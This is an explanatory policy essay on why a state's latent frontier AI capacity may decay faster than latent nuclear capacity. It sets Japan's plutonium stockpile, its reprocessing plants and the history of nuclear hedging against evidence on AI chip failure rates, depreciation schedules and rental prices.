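# Why latent frontier AI capacity may decay faster than latent nuclear capacity

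## What is a latent capacity, and how can it decay?

A latent capacity is the materials, facilities, people and knowledge that a state could use to build something it has not built. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Some countries with civilian nuclear industries could make a bomb within months or a few years but have chosen not to. Japan is the example scholars usually cite first. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given date, raises the similar question of whether a state could keep the ability to build such models without building them, and resume building when it needed to.

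Latent AI capacity may decay faster than latent nuclear capacity because its components lose their usefulness sooner. Plutonium remains usable for decades, while AI chips age in years and new models overtake old ones in months. Whether this comparison is sound depends on what the state would be keeping and what it means for that to decay.

### Latency, hedging and recessed deterrence

*Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022) takes its definition of nuclear latency from John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office. Carlson considers a state latent when its peaceful nuclear programme has given it capabilities that it could also use to make weapons. Because this definition doesn't depend on motive, a country can become latent more or less by accident. For example, it may extract plutonium from spent fuel to supply its power stations, but that plutonium could also be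 used in weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, permits this kind of latency.

Hedging is deliberate latency. The usual definition goes back to the political scientist Ariel Levite, whose *Never Say Never Again* (2002) described a national strategy of maintaining, "or at least appearing to maintain", an option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly from a country's own technical base, within several weeks to a few years. Appearance matters because a hedge can influence neighbours and allies who merely believe it exists.

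The term "recessed deterrence" comes from Indian strategic writing. Shahid (2023), in *Critical Appraisal of Recessed Deterrence in South Asia*, credits it to Jasjit Singh, an Indian air commodore turned strategist, and its later development to Ashley Tellis, then an analyst at the American research institute RAND. Ghoshal (2016), in *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture*, cites a 1996 Reuters report in which Singh used the phrase, and quotes his definition from a 1998 chapter: a credible capability that a country can draw on for political purposes and turn into a deployed arsenal "within a defined time-frame". Singh was therefore an early user of the term, though others may have used it before him.

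Writers have since used the phrase for two different postures. Ghoshal and Shahid use it for a state that has warheads but stores them apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. They use "non-weaponised deterrence" for a state that gathers fissile material but stops short of a finished warhead. Tellis (2001), in *India's Emerging Nuclear Posture*, used "recessed deterrent" for a state that develops the various elements of a deterrent without producing a standing force. Under his version, as Shahid reports it, India would make no new weapons but would keep reprocessing spent fuel, enriching uranium, producing fissile material and developing missiles.

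Tellis's usage is closer to Japan's position, and it suggests a broader term. A recessed capacity is a latent capacity that a state deliberately maintains but chooses not to complete. Such a capacity need not be idle, since the India Tellis described would have continued everything except the last step at the usual pace.

The disarmament literature has two related concepts. Jonathan Schell's "weaponless deterrence", from his book *The Abolition* (1984), is based on the idea that the ability to build nuclear weapons has some deterrent value of its own (Ford 2010, *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*). The "virtual nuclear arsenals" in Michael Mazarr's edited volume *Nuclear Weapons in a Transformed World* are weapons that states have taken out of service and keep dismantled.

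### Breakout time and the slow step

Breakout time is the time from a decision to build until the first usable result. Nuclear analysts often use the term more narrowly. Albessard, for instance, defines it as the time a state able to produce fissile material would take to produce enough for a first device. Fissile material here means uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Albessard also notes that the term mostly comes up in connection with Iran.

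Analysts can use the narrow definition because producing the material is usually the slow step. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and weapon designers typically want around 90 per cent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is only about 1 per cent heavier and behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate the two. Enrichment plants instead spin uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the concentration of uranium-235.

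Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Operators then let the spent fuel cool, dissolve it behind heavy shielding and remove the plutonium chemically. This is called reprocessing. Both routes need large, specialised plants that take years to build, and hiring more physicists does little to speed them up.

A state that already holds separated plutonium, the product of reprocessing, has therefore done the slow part in advance. On the narrow definition, Japan's breakout time ought to be close to zero, yet Albessard (2026) reports in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* that analysts have often put it at between six months and a year. That estimate makes more sense if it covers the remaining work, which isn't trivial. Albessard lists detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation among the techniques that Japan has not fully mastered.

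### Is Japan hedging?

Japan relies on an American promise to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. It has also built a civilian nuclear industry that Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013), described as giving it the full spectrum of fuel-cycle capabilities, including enrichment, reprocessing and a stockpile of separated plutonium. They said no other state without nuclear weapons had this full spectrum. Twenty years earlier, in a chapter of *Nuclear Deterrence Problems and Perspectives in the 1990s*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Singh had put Japan among the "threshold" states with a proven and extensive technological base. Levite called Japan "the most salient example of nuclear hedging to date".

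Whether Japan meant to end up here is disputed. Samuels and Schoff think it did. They point to Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who in 1957 had his legal advisers declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defence, and to a 1969 Foreign Ministry policy study, which stated that, whether or not Japan joined the NPT, it would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons".

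The rival account attributes Japan's plutonium programme to energy needs. Japan has little fuel of its own, and Albessard (2026) traces the programme to the mid-1970s, when the oil crises gave the government a strong reason to cut fossil fuel imports. He considers it impossible to prove that anyone coordinated a latency strategy at the highest level. Officials studied the nuclear option, notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, but none of those studies favoured building a bomb. The historian Akira Kurosaki attributes the capability's persistence partly to inaction within Japan's nuclear bureaucracy and scientific institutions. Llewelyn Hughes, a political scientist, also rejects the word "hedging", though Samuels and Schoff quote him as conceding that the door to a Japanese bomb "remains ajar".

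The 1969 study is the best piece of evidence for a hedge. It predates the oil crises, so energy policy can't be the full explanation. But a policy study by one ministry doesn't show that successive governments followed a strategy for half a century, and Levite (2019) himself has warned that research on such questions depends on high-quality primary data. Both accounts may well be true, with some diplomats wanting an option and the energy planners building one for their own reasons.

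Intent affects decay mainly because it determines who pays to maintain the capability. Ford distinguishes a capability that a state maintains deliberately, as insurance, from one that it has only because it owns dual-use technology. The deliberate capability lasts as long as a government will fund something it hopes never to use, while the by-product lasts as long as the industry behind it makes economic sense.

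### What frontier AI requires

Writers on AI policy borrow from nuclear history a great deal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so, and found that some of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, a physical input that governments could control at its source. Chips are only one item on the list, however. To build a frontier model, a developer needs:

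- specialised chips in very large numbers, wired together so that they work as one machine
- electric power to run and cool them
- data, which includes text, images, computer code and practice tasks with checkable answers
- weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output
- skilled staff, who know how to design a training run and rescue it when it goes wrong

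Weights are on the list, even though they are also the product, because developers often train an existing model further or use it to generate data and write code for the next one.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer feeds text to the model in small pieces, and the model predicts each next piece. An algorithm then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of pieces the model predicts well, and further rounds of training reward it for useful answers or completed tasks. Inference is running the trained model to serve users. During inference, the chips compute the output without changing the weights.

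A common rule of thumb shows how the two compare in cost. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each piece of text, and inference takes about two. For a model with N weights and D pieces of training text, training compute (the total number of calculations used to train the model) comes to roughly 6ND. Generating one piece of output takes about 2N. Dividing the first by the second gives 3D, so a model trained on 10 trillion pieces of text has used as much computing as it would need to write 30 trillion, and the developer pays all of this before the first user gets an answer. (The rule leaves out the later rounds of training, and for models that switch on only some of their weights at a time, N should count only the active ones.)

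"AI capacity" can therefore mean the ability to run an existing model or the ability to make a better one. A state can run an existing model if it has a copy of the weights and enough chips for inference. To make a better one, it also needs a large training cluster, data and skilled people. The nuclear analogy is imperfect here because plutonium ends up inside the bomb, whereas chips stay in the data centre after training and the weights leave as a file. Fissile material is like chips in being scarce and hard to make, but it is more like the weights as something a state might store for a crisis.

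### Three senses of decay

People say that a stockpile "decays" when they mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

The simplest way a latent capacity can decay is physical loss, in which the asset breaks, corrodes or changes composition. For example, a torch battery forgotten in a drawer can leak and stop working. The owner can only guard against this by maintaining or replacing the asset.

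Economic ageing happens to assets that still work. An old incandescent bulb gives as much light as it always did, but an LED gives the same light for a small fraction of the electricity, so a household can save money by replacing a working bulb. In general, replacement pays once the running cost of the old equipment exceeds the running cost of the new plus its purchase price, spread over its life. This comparison only covers money, so the old bulb is still useful to someone who can't buy an LED or who needs light tonight whatever it costs. For the same reason, a government might keep old equipment for an emergency when a company would have to replace it to stay competitive.

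Loss of place happens when an asset performs as well as it always did but its rivals move ahead. A swimmer who clocks the same time every year will fall in her club's rankings if the other members get faster, even though she has lost no ability. Looking after her health or spending more to swim the same time won't restore her rank. She has to get faster, or the others have to stop improving.

### A fixed threshold and a moving one

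The threshold for nuclear capacity is fixed. The weapon that destroyed Nagasaki would still destroy a city today, and a state that could have built one in 1990 and has lost none of that ability can still build one, however many warheads other states have added. The threshold for frontier AI rises whenever the leader trains a better model. A state that could have trained the world's best model three years ago, and has fully kept that ability, can now train only a model that is three years behind the frontier.

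A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Let K be the state's usable computing power and L that of the leading developer, and call K/L the state's frontier share. If K shrinks at a continuous rate d while L grows at a rate g, then after t years

K/L = (K₀/L₀) · e^(−(d+g)t)

where K₀ and L₀ are the starting values. A latent nuclear power has to worry about d. A latent AI power has to worry about d and g together, and can do nothing about g on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader doubles its computing power every year and the state keeps every chip in working order, so that d is zero. A state that began with half the leader's computing power has about 6 per cent of it after three years.

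The contrast is less clean than this suggests, partly because the nuclear threshold can also move. One crude bomb is a fixed target, but a force that can deter a well-armed enemy may not be. Singh thought recessed deterrence required an operationally tested missile, and spoke of two or three dozen tests. Ford similarly argues that a country rebuilding its arsenal after disarmament would need much more from its industry to make weapons that can threaten hardened military targets than to make crude ones aimed at cities. If the enemy hardens more targets or improves its missile defences, the nuclear threshold rises too, though far more slowly than the AI frontier.

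Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Because AI has so many uses, whether a latent capacity decays depends largely on what the state wants it for. If a ministry wants a model to translate documents, the threshold is fixed, and a preserved model will keep meeting it as long as there are chips to run it. If the ministry wants to defend its networks against attackers who use the newest models, the threshold depends on what those attackers can do.

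## How long do plutonium stocks and reprocessing plants keep?

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, its Cabinet Office reported in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Only about 9.9 tonnes was in Japan. Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8 tonnes, all from spent fuel that Japanese utilities had sent there for reprocessing.

The total barely changed during 2025, because nobody separated any new plutonium for Japan and no Japanese reactor burned any. The part held in Japan grew by 1.3 tonnes when the utility Kansai Electric Power received mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from France for its Takahama reactors. MOX blends plutonium oxide with uranium oxide so that ordinary power reactors can use the plutonium.

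### What 44 tonnes would amount to

Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Japan's plutonium stockpile could arm "thousands of atomic bombs", and other accounts put the number at about 5,500. That figure comes from dividing the stockpile's 44,392 kg by 8 kg, which gives 5,549. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian material out of weapons, treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

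The IAEA uses the 8 kg figure to decide how closely to watch a facility. Dividing Japan's plutonium stock by 8 kg greatly overstates how many weapons Japan could build, mainly because 78 per cent of the plutonium is in Britain and France, whose governments would have to agree to release it. Excluding that plutonium lowers the figure to about 1,240. About 2.9 tonnes of the plutonium in Japan is already in finished fuel or in research facilities. The remaining 7 tonnes, mostly mixed-oxide powder, is about 880 significant quantities.

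Japan also couldn't take much of this material unnoticed. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use. In the accounting behind that conclusion, recorded and measured plutonium at the reprocessing sites differed by 3.2 kg for 2025, less than half a significant quantity. A government that wanted the plutonium for weapons would probably have to take it openly, by withdrawing from the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It would also break promises to its suppliers. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, about 150 of the 213 tonnes of plutonium in the country, most of it still in spent fuel, fall under Japan's cooperation agreement with the United States. That agreement forbids using the material in explosives.

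Plutonium comes in several isotopes, forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons, and the mix affects how easily it can be used in a weapon. Weapons programmes have generally preferred plutonium with more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. In Japan's stock, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the two isotopes the Cabinet Office counts as fissile, together make up about 66 per cent. Power companies leave fuel in their reactors for longer than a weapons programme would, so heavier isotopes build up, which give off extra heat and stray neutrons. This makes the material harder to use in a weapon and the result less predictable, though a weapon is still possible. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg to nearly all plutonium, whatever its grade.

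So 5,500 is a poor estimate of an arsenal, but the correction matters less for judging latency. Even a small fraction of the 7 tonnes of powder would be enough for the first weapons of any plausible programme, so how long the powder stays usable is more important.

### How plutonium ages

Plutonium is radioactive, so some of it is always turning into other elements. Each isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of any quantity of it decays. If N₀ is the starting quantity and T the half-life, the quantity left after t years is

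N = N₀ · 2^(−t/T)

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so more than 99.9 per cent of it remains after 25 years in storage. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of only about 14.3 years, so about 30 per cent of it remains by then (2^(−25/14.3)). The other 70 per cent has decayed into americium-241, which has a half-life of about 430 years. Because americium-241 decays much more slowly than plutonium-241, it keeps accumulating in a sealed container for roughly 70 years.

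An illustrative 100 kg batch of civil plutonium, with the same 66 per cent fissile share as Japan's stock, contains 56 kg of plutonium-239 and 10 kg of plutonium-241. After 25 years, only 3 kg of the plutonium-241 is left, and about 7 kg of americium has formed in its place. The batch now contains about 93 kg of plutonium, of which 59 kg is fissile. Without any renewal, the fissile share has fallen only from 66 to about 63 per cent.

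Japan's holding in Britain shows the same process on a larger scale. *State of Separated Plutonium*, a set of tables from Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, lists the holding at 21,805 kg at the end of 2020, of which 14,528 kg was fissile. By the end of 2025, according to Cabinet Office figures, the total and the fissile part had each fallen by 112 kg. The equal losses suggest decay of plutonium-241, the only one of the two fissile isotopes that decays fast enough to notice. The annual loss shrank from 25 kg in 2021 to 20 kg in 2025, about as expected for an isotope with a 14-year half-life.

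These are probably calculated corrections, since the Cabinet Office says it allows for the decay of plutonium-241 held abroad, but they still show the scale of the loss. Plutonium-241 loses a little under 5 per cent of its remaining quantity each year, so a loss of 20 kg implies that only about 420 kg of it was left, or 2 per cent of the British holding. Over the five years, the whole holding shrank by half a per cent.

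### What ageing does to civil fuel

Ageing makes plutonium harder to turn into reactor fuel, even though little of the material is lost. Americium-241 emits more gamma radiation than the plutonium-241 it forms from, so workers handling old plutonium powder receive a higher dose unless the plant has thicker shielding or does more of the work by remote control. Americium also absorbs neutrons without readily splitting. Fuel made from an old batch therefore needs more plutonium to give the same energy, to replace the lost plutonium-241 and compensate for the americium.

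Fuel plants limit how much americium they will accept. An owner whose plutonium is over the limit can blend it with a younger batch or have the americium removed chemically. Chemical removal is possible because americium is a different element, but it requires a suitable plant with a licence to run.

The plutonium at Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan with a large unfinished reprocessing plant, is a real case of roughly this age. The plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, separated about 3.6 tonnes there in test runs that began in 2006. It plans to start making fuel at a neighbouring plant in the fiscal year from April 2030 to March 2031. By then, any plutonium from the first runs will have been in storage for about 24 years and will have kept about 31 per cent of its plutonium-241. New plutonium will also have to wait, because the operators expect to take about four years from recovering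 plutonium at Rokkasho to delivering finished fuel to a power station, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which advises the government on nuclear policy.

Deliberate use removes plutonium much faster than decay does. According to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, Japanese reactors took in 631 kg in 2023, while decay and small accounting differences removed only about 45 kg. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission has had a policy of reducing the stock since 2018, and it expects the Takahama plant to use another 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026. A government that wanted a large plutonium reserve for its own sake would be unlikely to set such a policy, but at 0.7 tonnes a year Japan would need more than 60 years to use up its stock.

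### Tokai closes

The plants have a much worse record. Japan has built two sizeable reprocessing plants, and neither recovered any plutonium in 2025.

The older one, at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, began handling spent fuel in 1977. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the plant's owner, the state-backed Japan Atomic Energy Agency, decided in 2014 to scrap it. The government had tightened its safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns, and the agency judged that the new rules would be too hard for Tokai to meet. The regulator now lists the plant as being decommissioned.

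Closing Tokai disrupted other parts of the nuclear programme. The agency had planned to send it the spent fuel from Fugen, a retired experimental reactor, by March 2018. After the closure, the agency looked into reprocessing the fuel overseas, but the talks went slowly and it postponed the transfer by nine years.

The standard that Tokai had to meet to operate went up, which is not quite physical loss, economic ageing or loss of place. In that respect, a reprocessing plant has its own moving threshold, set by the safety regulator.

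### Rokkasho, 27 postponements later

Construction of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and uses the same technology as the French plant at La Hague (World Nuclear News, *Further two-year delay to Japanese MOX plant*). Although this technology already worked in France, completion has been postponed 27 times, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and the regulator still lists the plant as under construction.

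Part of the delay came from trouble with the waste furnace, which stopped the test runs for about three and a half years. Removing the plutonium and uranium from dissolved fuel leaves an intensely radioactive liquid. The operator has to vitrify this liquid, which means melting it together with glass and pouring the mixture into canisters, where it sets solid. A plant that can't do this reliably soon has to stop reprocessing, because the liquid accumulates in its tanks.

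After Fukushima the company also had to show that Rokkasho met the new safety rules. The regulator finished reviewing the basic design in 2020 and then moved on to the detailed design, which was still under review in 2026. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), from an independent group of nuclear experts, attributes much of the most recent postponement to the "ground model", the company's description of how the ground beneath the plant would behave in an earthquake. Unfinished construction work caused hardly any of the delay at this stage. In July 2024 Aomori Prefecture, where Rokkasho is located, recorded that the main construction work was about 99 per cent complete and the tests with real spent fuel about 96 per cent complete.

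The 27th postponement, in August 2024, moved the plant's completion to fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. By June 2026 Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited had gone through all the design items on its list with the regulator, including 2,508 pieces of equipment and more than 14,000 sections of piping. In *Progress towards Completion of the Reprocessing Plant* (2026), it allowed another three to four months to prepare the amended application, which the regulator has to approve. Kansai Electric Power said that month, in *Progress on the Spent Fuel Roadmap* (2026), that the target still stood, partly because Japan Nuclear Fuel would now inspect the furnace while training staff for severe accidents, rather than afterwards.

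Few people outside the industry and the central government seem to believe in the March 2027 completion date. Aomori's governor told reporters that the plant "will definitely be delayed" again. When the Nuclear Regulation Authority met the company on 7 September 2026, the company was still preparing the application. The regulator told it to decide how the safety rules would cover test runs before completion, and to explain where it proposed to use substitute inspections. The company had wanted to leave the full check of the furnace until after completion, which one member of the prefectural assembly thought would make the word "completion" meaningless.

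Even if the company meets the target, Rokkasho won't produce plutonium straight away. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the company plans to recover the first 0.6 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027. In Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's own plan, output rises to 1.4 tonnes in fiscal 2028 and falls to 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2029, with no reprocessing in the first half of that year. The company says it allowed for replacing the furnace, which probably explains the pause. In fiscal 2030 the plant would process 400 tonnes of fuel, half its design capacity, and recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium.

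The cost has grown along with the delays. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) gives 3.7 trillion yen (about $25 billion) for construction and 15.6 trillion yen for the whole project, including 40 years of operation and dismantling. The nearly 12 trillion yen beyond construction averages about 300 billion yen per year of planned operation.

### What a state has to keep paying for

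Separated plutonium comes closest of anything in Japan's nuclear latency to keeping by itself. It still needs guards, sound containers and constant accounting. In 2025 Japan's inspectors spent 717 person-days at reprocessing facilities, more than a third of the national total, though those facilities recovered no plutonium that year. But none of this work involves replacing the stored plutonium. The plutonium-239 will last longer than any government, and a state can put off dealing with the americium.

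A reprocessing plant needs continued spending even when it stands idle. Japanese officials attributed part of Rokkasho's latest cost increase to maintaining the plant until its new completion date. It is also uncertain whether idle pipes still work. After discussions with the regulator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited agreed to check for leaks by running liquid through systems now in use, because it wanted more assurance than old inspection results and maintenance records could give. It intends to do the same, as far as possible, for systems that are out of use. In July 2026 the company also said that it would add limits on its stored radioactive liquid to the plant's safety rules, because storing the liquid is risky.

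A government that wanted weapons might ignore some of these obstacles. It could suspend the earthquake review and run Rokkasho as it is, accepting a risk it would never accept for electricity. The long regulatory delay therefore makes the plant look less available than it might be in an emergency. But the government would still have to repair physical faults, such as a faulty furnace or a leaking pipe. A government order could no longer bring Tokai back into service, and less of the plant is left to restart as its owner continues to dismantle it.

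Japan wouldn't need Rokkasho to make a first weapon, because it already has the plutonium in store. That leaves open whether Japan has people who could do the rest of the work. Reprocessing plants would matter if Japan wanted to replace plutonium that its reactors burn, remove americium from old batches, or use the 201 tonnes of plutonium still inside spent fuel in the country. That is about twenty times its separated stock at home, and nobody in Japan can extract it in any quantity without a working plant. Japan is still paying to finish Rokkasho mainly because the government and the utilities plan to recycle fuel. The Associated Press notes that Britain, Germany and the United States all gave up reprocessing, largely because of its cost and technical difficulty.

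## How fast do AI chips lose their value?

Japan's plutonium in Britain shrank by half a per cent in five years. The 9 per cent annual loss that news reports often quote for AI chips is calculated correctly, but it counts interruptions to work, and a chip that interrupts work is often still usable. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), for example, cited the figure as a failure rate from Meta, next to an analyst's remark that the chips run so hot that some burn out.

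Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Its data-centre models include, from oldest to newest, the V100, the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200.

### How many chips fail for good?

The 9 per cent comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of the stoppages to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-speed memory packaged with them, which makes 220. Scaling that up to a year gives

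(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 stoppages a year for every 100 GPUs.

That count doesn't show how many GPUs Meta scrapped. In a large training run, every chip waits for the others at each step, so one GPU that stops responding halts the whole job, even if a reset fixes it. A faulty GPU can also halt the job several times before anyone removes it. The figure is also out of date, since it describes a single cluster in 2024.

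Meta's newer data are mixed. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a run with about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPU memory and GPU computation caused 30 per cent of them. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 3 GPU-related stoppages a year per 100 GPUs. But they expect a 100,000-GPU cluster to fail every 18 minutes, and if GPUs cause the same share of those failures, the rate is back to about 9. They don't explain the difference. Stoppages can also far outnumber broken machines. In their data, 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers came from only seven servers.

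*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing AI clusters, covers 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days in late 2025. It lists ten GPU faults, equivalent to 13 a year per 100 GPUs. The recommended response to each type of fault was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

The most direct evidence on permanent loss comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a year-long test of a cluster built from 128 very old, second-hand V100 GPUs. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 logged incidents. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is an annual failure rate of 0.8 per cent, although with a single failure the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. The team had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones, which lowered the measured failure rate.

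Some earlier GPUs failed much sooner. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its estimate of hardware wear on the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the original parts may have been unusually poor.

These differences compound over a chip's life. A fleet that permanently loses 1 per cent of its chips a year has 94 per cent left after six years, while one that loses 9 per cent a year has 57 per cent left. A low rate fits better with how Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, is run. Its operators use GPUs intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

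### How companies write chips down

Most AI chips will probably stop being worth running before they break. Companies have to estimate when that will happen because accounting rules require them to depreciate equipment, which means spreading its cost over its expected useful life. They usually use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year.

Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip that brings in $12,000 a year after running costs. If the company expects the chip to last six years, it records $5,000 a year in depreciation and reports an annual profit of $7,000. If it expects three years, it records $10,000 and reports $2,000. The cash is the same either way, but after three years the chip is still worth $15,000 on the company's books under the six-year assumption and nothing under the three-year one.

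The big cloud companies lengthened their depreciation schedules during the early 2020s. The figures below come from a year-by-year list by theCUBE Research, company filings collected by Hudson Labs, and schedules for three specialist AI cloud companies in SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

| Company | Earlier server life | Server life in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years (2017) | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment |
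| Alphabet | 4 years (2017) | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 4 years (2017) | 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years (2024) | 5.5 years for most equipment |
| CoreWeave | | 6 years |
| Lambda | | 5 years |
| Nebius | | 4 years |

In January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its depreciation schedule. Amazon cited faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning" (Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* reproduces the filing). It had also just retired some equipment early, which added $920 million to its depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry. Meta's change contributed $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind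 spot in the AI boom*.

Both estimates could be reasonable. Under US rules, each company bases its estimate on how long it expects to use its own equipment, as National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) points out. Amazon rents computing power to customers who can ask for newer chips, while Meta mostly uses its chips for its own services and can decide for itself when an old one is good enough.

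### Burry's two to three years

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, criticised the longer depreciation schedules in November 2025. According to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, he argued that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, so companies that buy far more of them should not assume longer lives than before. He said the longer lives understate the companies' costs and inflate their profits, and he put the understatement at $176 billion for 2026 to 2028.

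That averages almost $59 billion a year. For scale, Li's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* put the combined annual depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion in June 2026. If Burry is right, the industry's reported profits are substantially too high.

Others had similar doubts. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told AFP that chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value within three to four years. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that chips of the H100's generation had few uses left once the B200's generation was out. Brightman, an analyst whose work Fortune (2026) covered, also thinks AI hardware has a much shorter life than the schedules assume. He treats an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, purchase price and cost of capital.

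Brightman's definition is sensible for an investor deciding whether to buy a chip, but it is a poor guide to when the chip becomes useless. The owner can't recover the purchase price by switching the chip off, so a chip that never earns back its price may still be worth running. Burry's product cycle has a similar weakness. It measures how often Nvidia releases a better chip, but a new release doesn't by itself make older chips useless.

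Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), the research firm Alpine Macro added that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at its launch, and that Google was running its own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. The firm also expected Chinese buyers to want old chips for as long as their domestic supply lagged. Rental prices are a better test of how fast chips lose value, because Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer and a chip running at full capacity could still be earning very little.

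### Rents in 2026

*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports data from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that rents for both the A100 and the H100 rose in 2026. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour to rent in January and nearly $3 by August. If Burry's figure were the A100's working life, one bought in 2020 would have been out of use by 2023.

In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from another tracker, Ornn Data, which news reports describe differently. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise in the H100's rent since January at 35 per cent, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54 per cent and the A100's at 9 per cent. The second report's figures may instead measure how far rents stood above a steady six-year decline, which is how Asianet Newsable describes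 the 9 per cent. Both reports say that old chips became more expensive to rent, though Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and so has a reason to publicise good news.

Chinese rental prices show the same thing. A server of eight H100s rented for an average of 81,500 yuan a month in September, according to *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* from SMM, a Shanghai company that tracks commodity prices. By October, an A100 server in the same region averaged 39,000 yuan a month and the price was rising, according to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up*. The A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as the H100 but rented for almost half the price.

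This is strong evidence against the idea that a chip is worthless after three years, but weaker evidence for a six-year depreciation schedule, because rents depend on shortages. In the first quarter of 2026, before demand picked up, H100 and B200 rents had fallen about 23 per cent below their January level. The accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal similarly argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

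Old chips' resale prices have fallen further than their rents. National Law Review cites a report that some H100s were selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, when straight-line depreciation over six years would leave half. Cao and colleagues found that an A100, which launched at $12,000, sold for $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years later. That is 16 per cent of the launch price, when the six-year schedule would have left almost nothing. The V100's price fell much further. It launched at $10,000, the team paid about $200 each for theirs when the model was six years old, and by March 2026 the price was $60.

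### When it pays to replace a working chip

An owner deciding whether to keep an old chip should compare its rent with its running cost. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. If we double that to allow for cooling and the rest of the server, and assume a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour. The chip rents for nearly $3 an hour, so the owner would keep it until it broke or rents collapsed.

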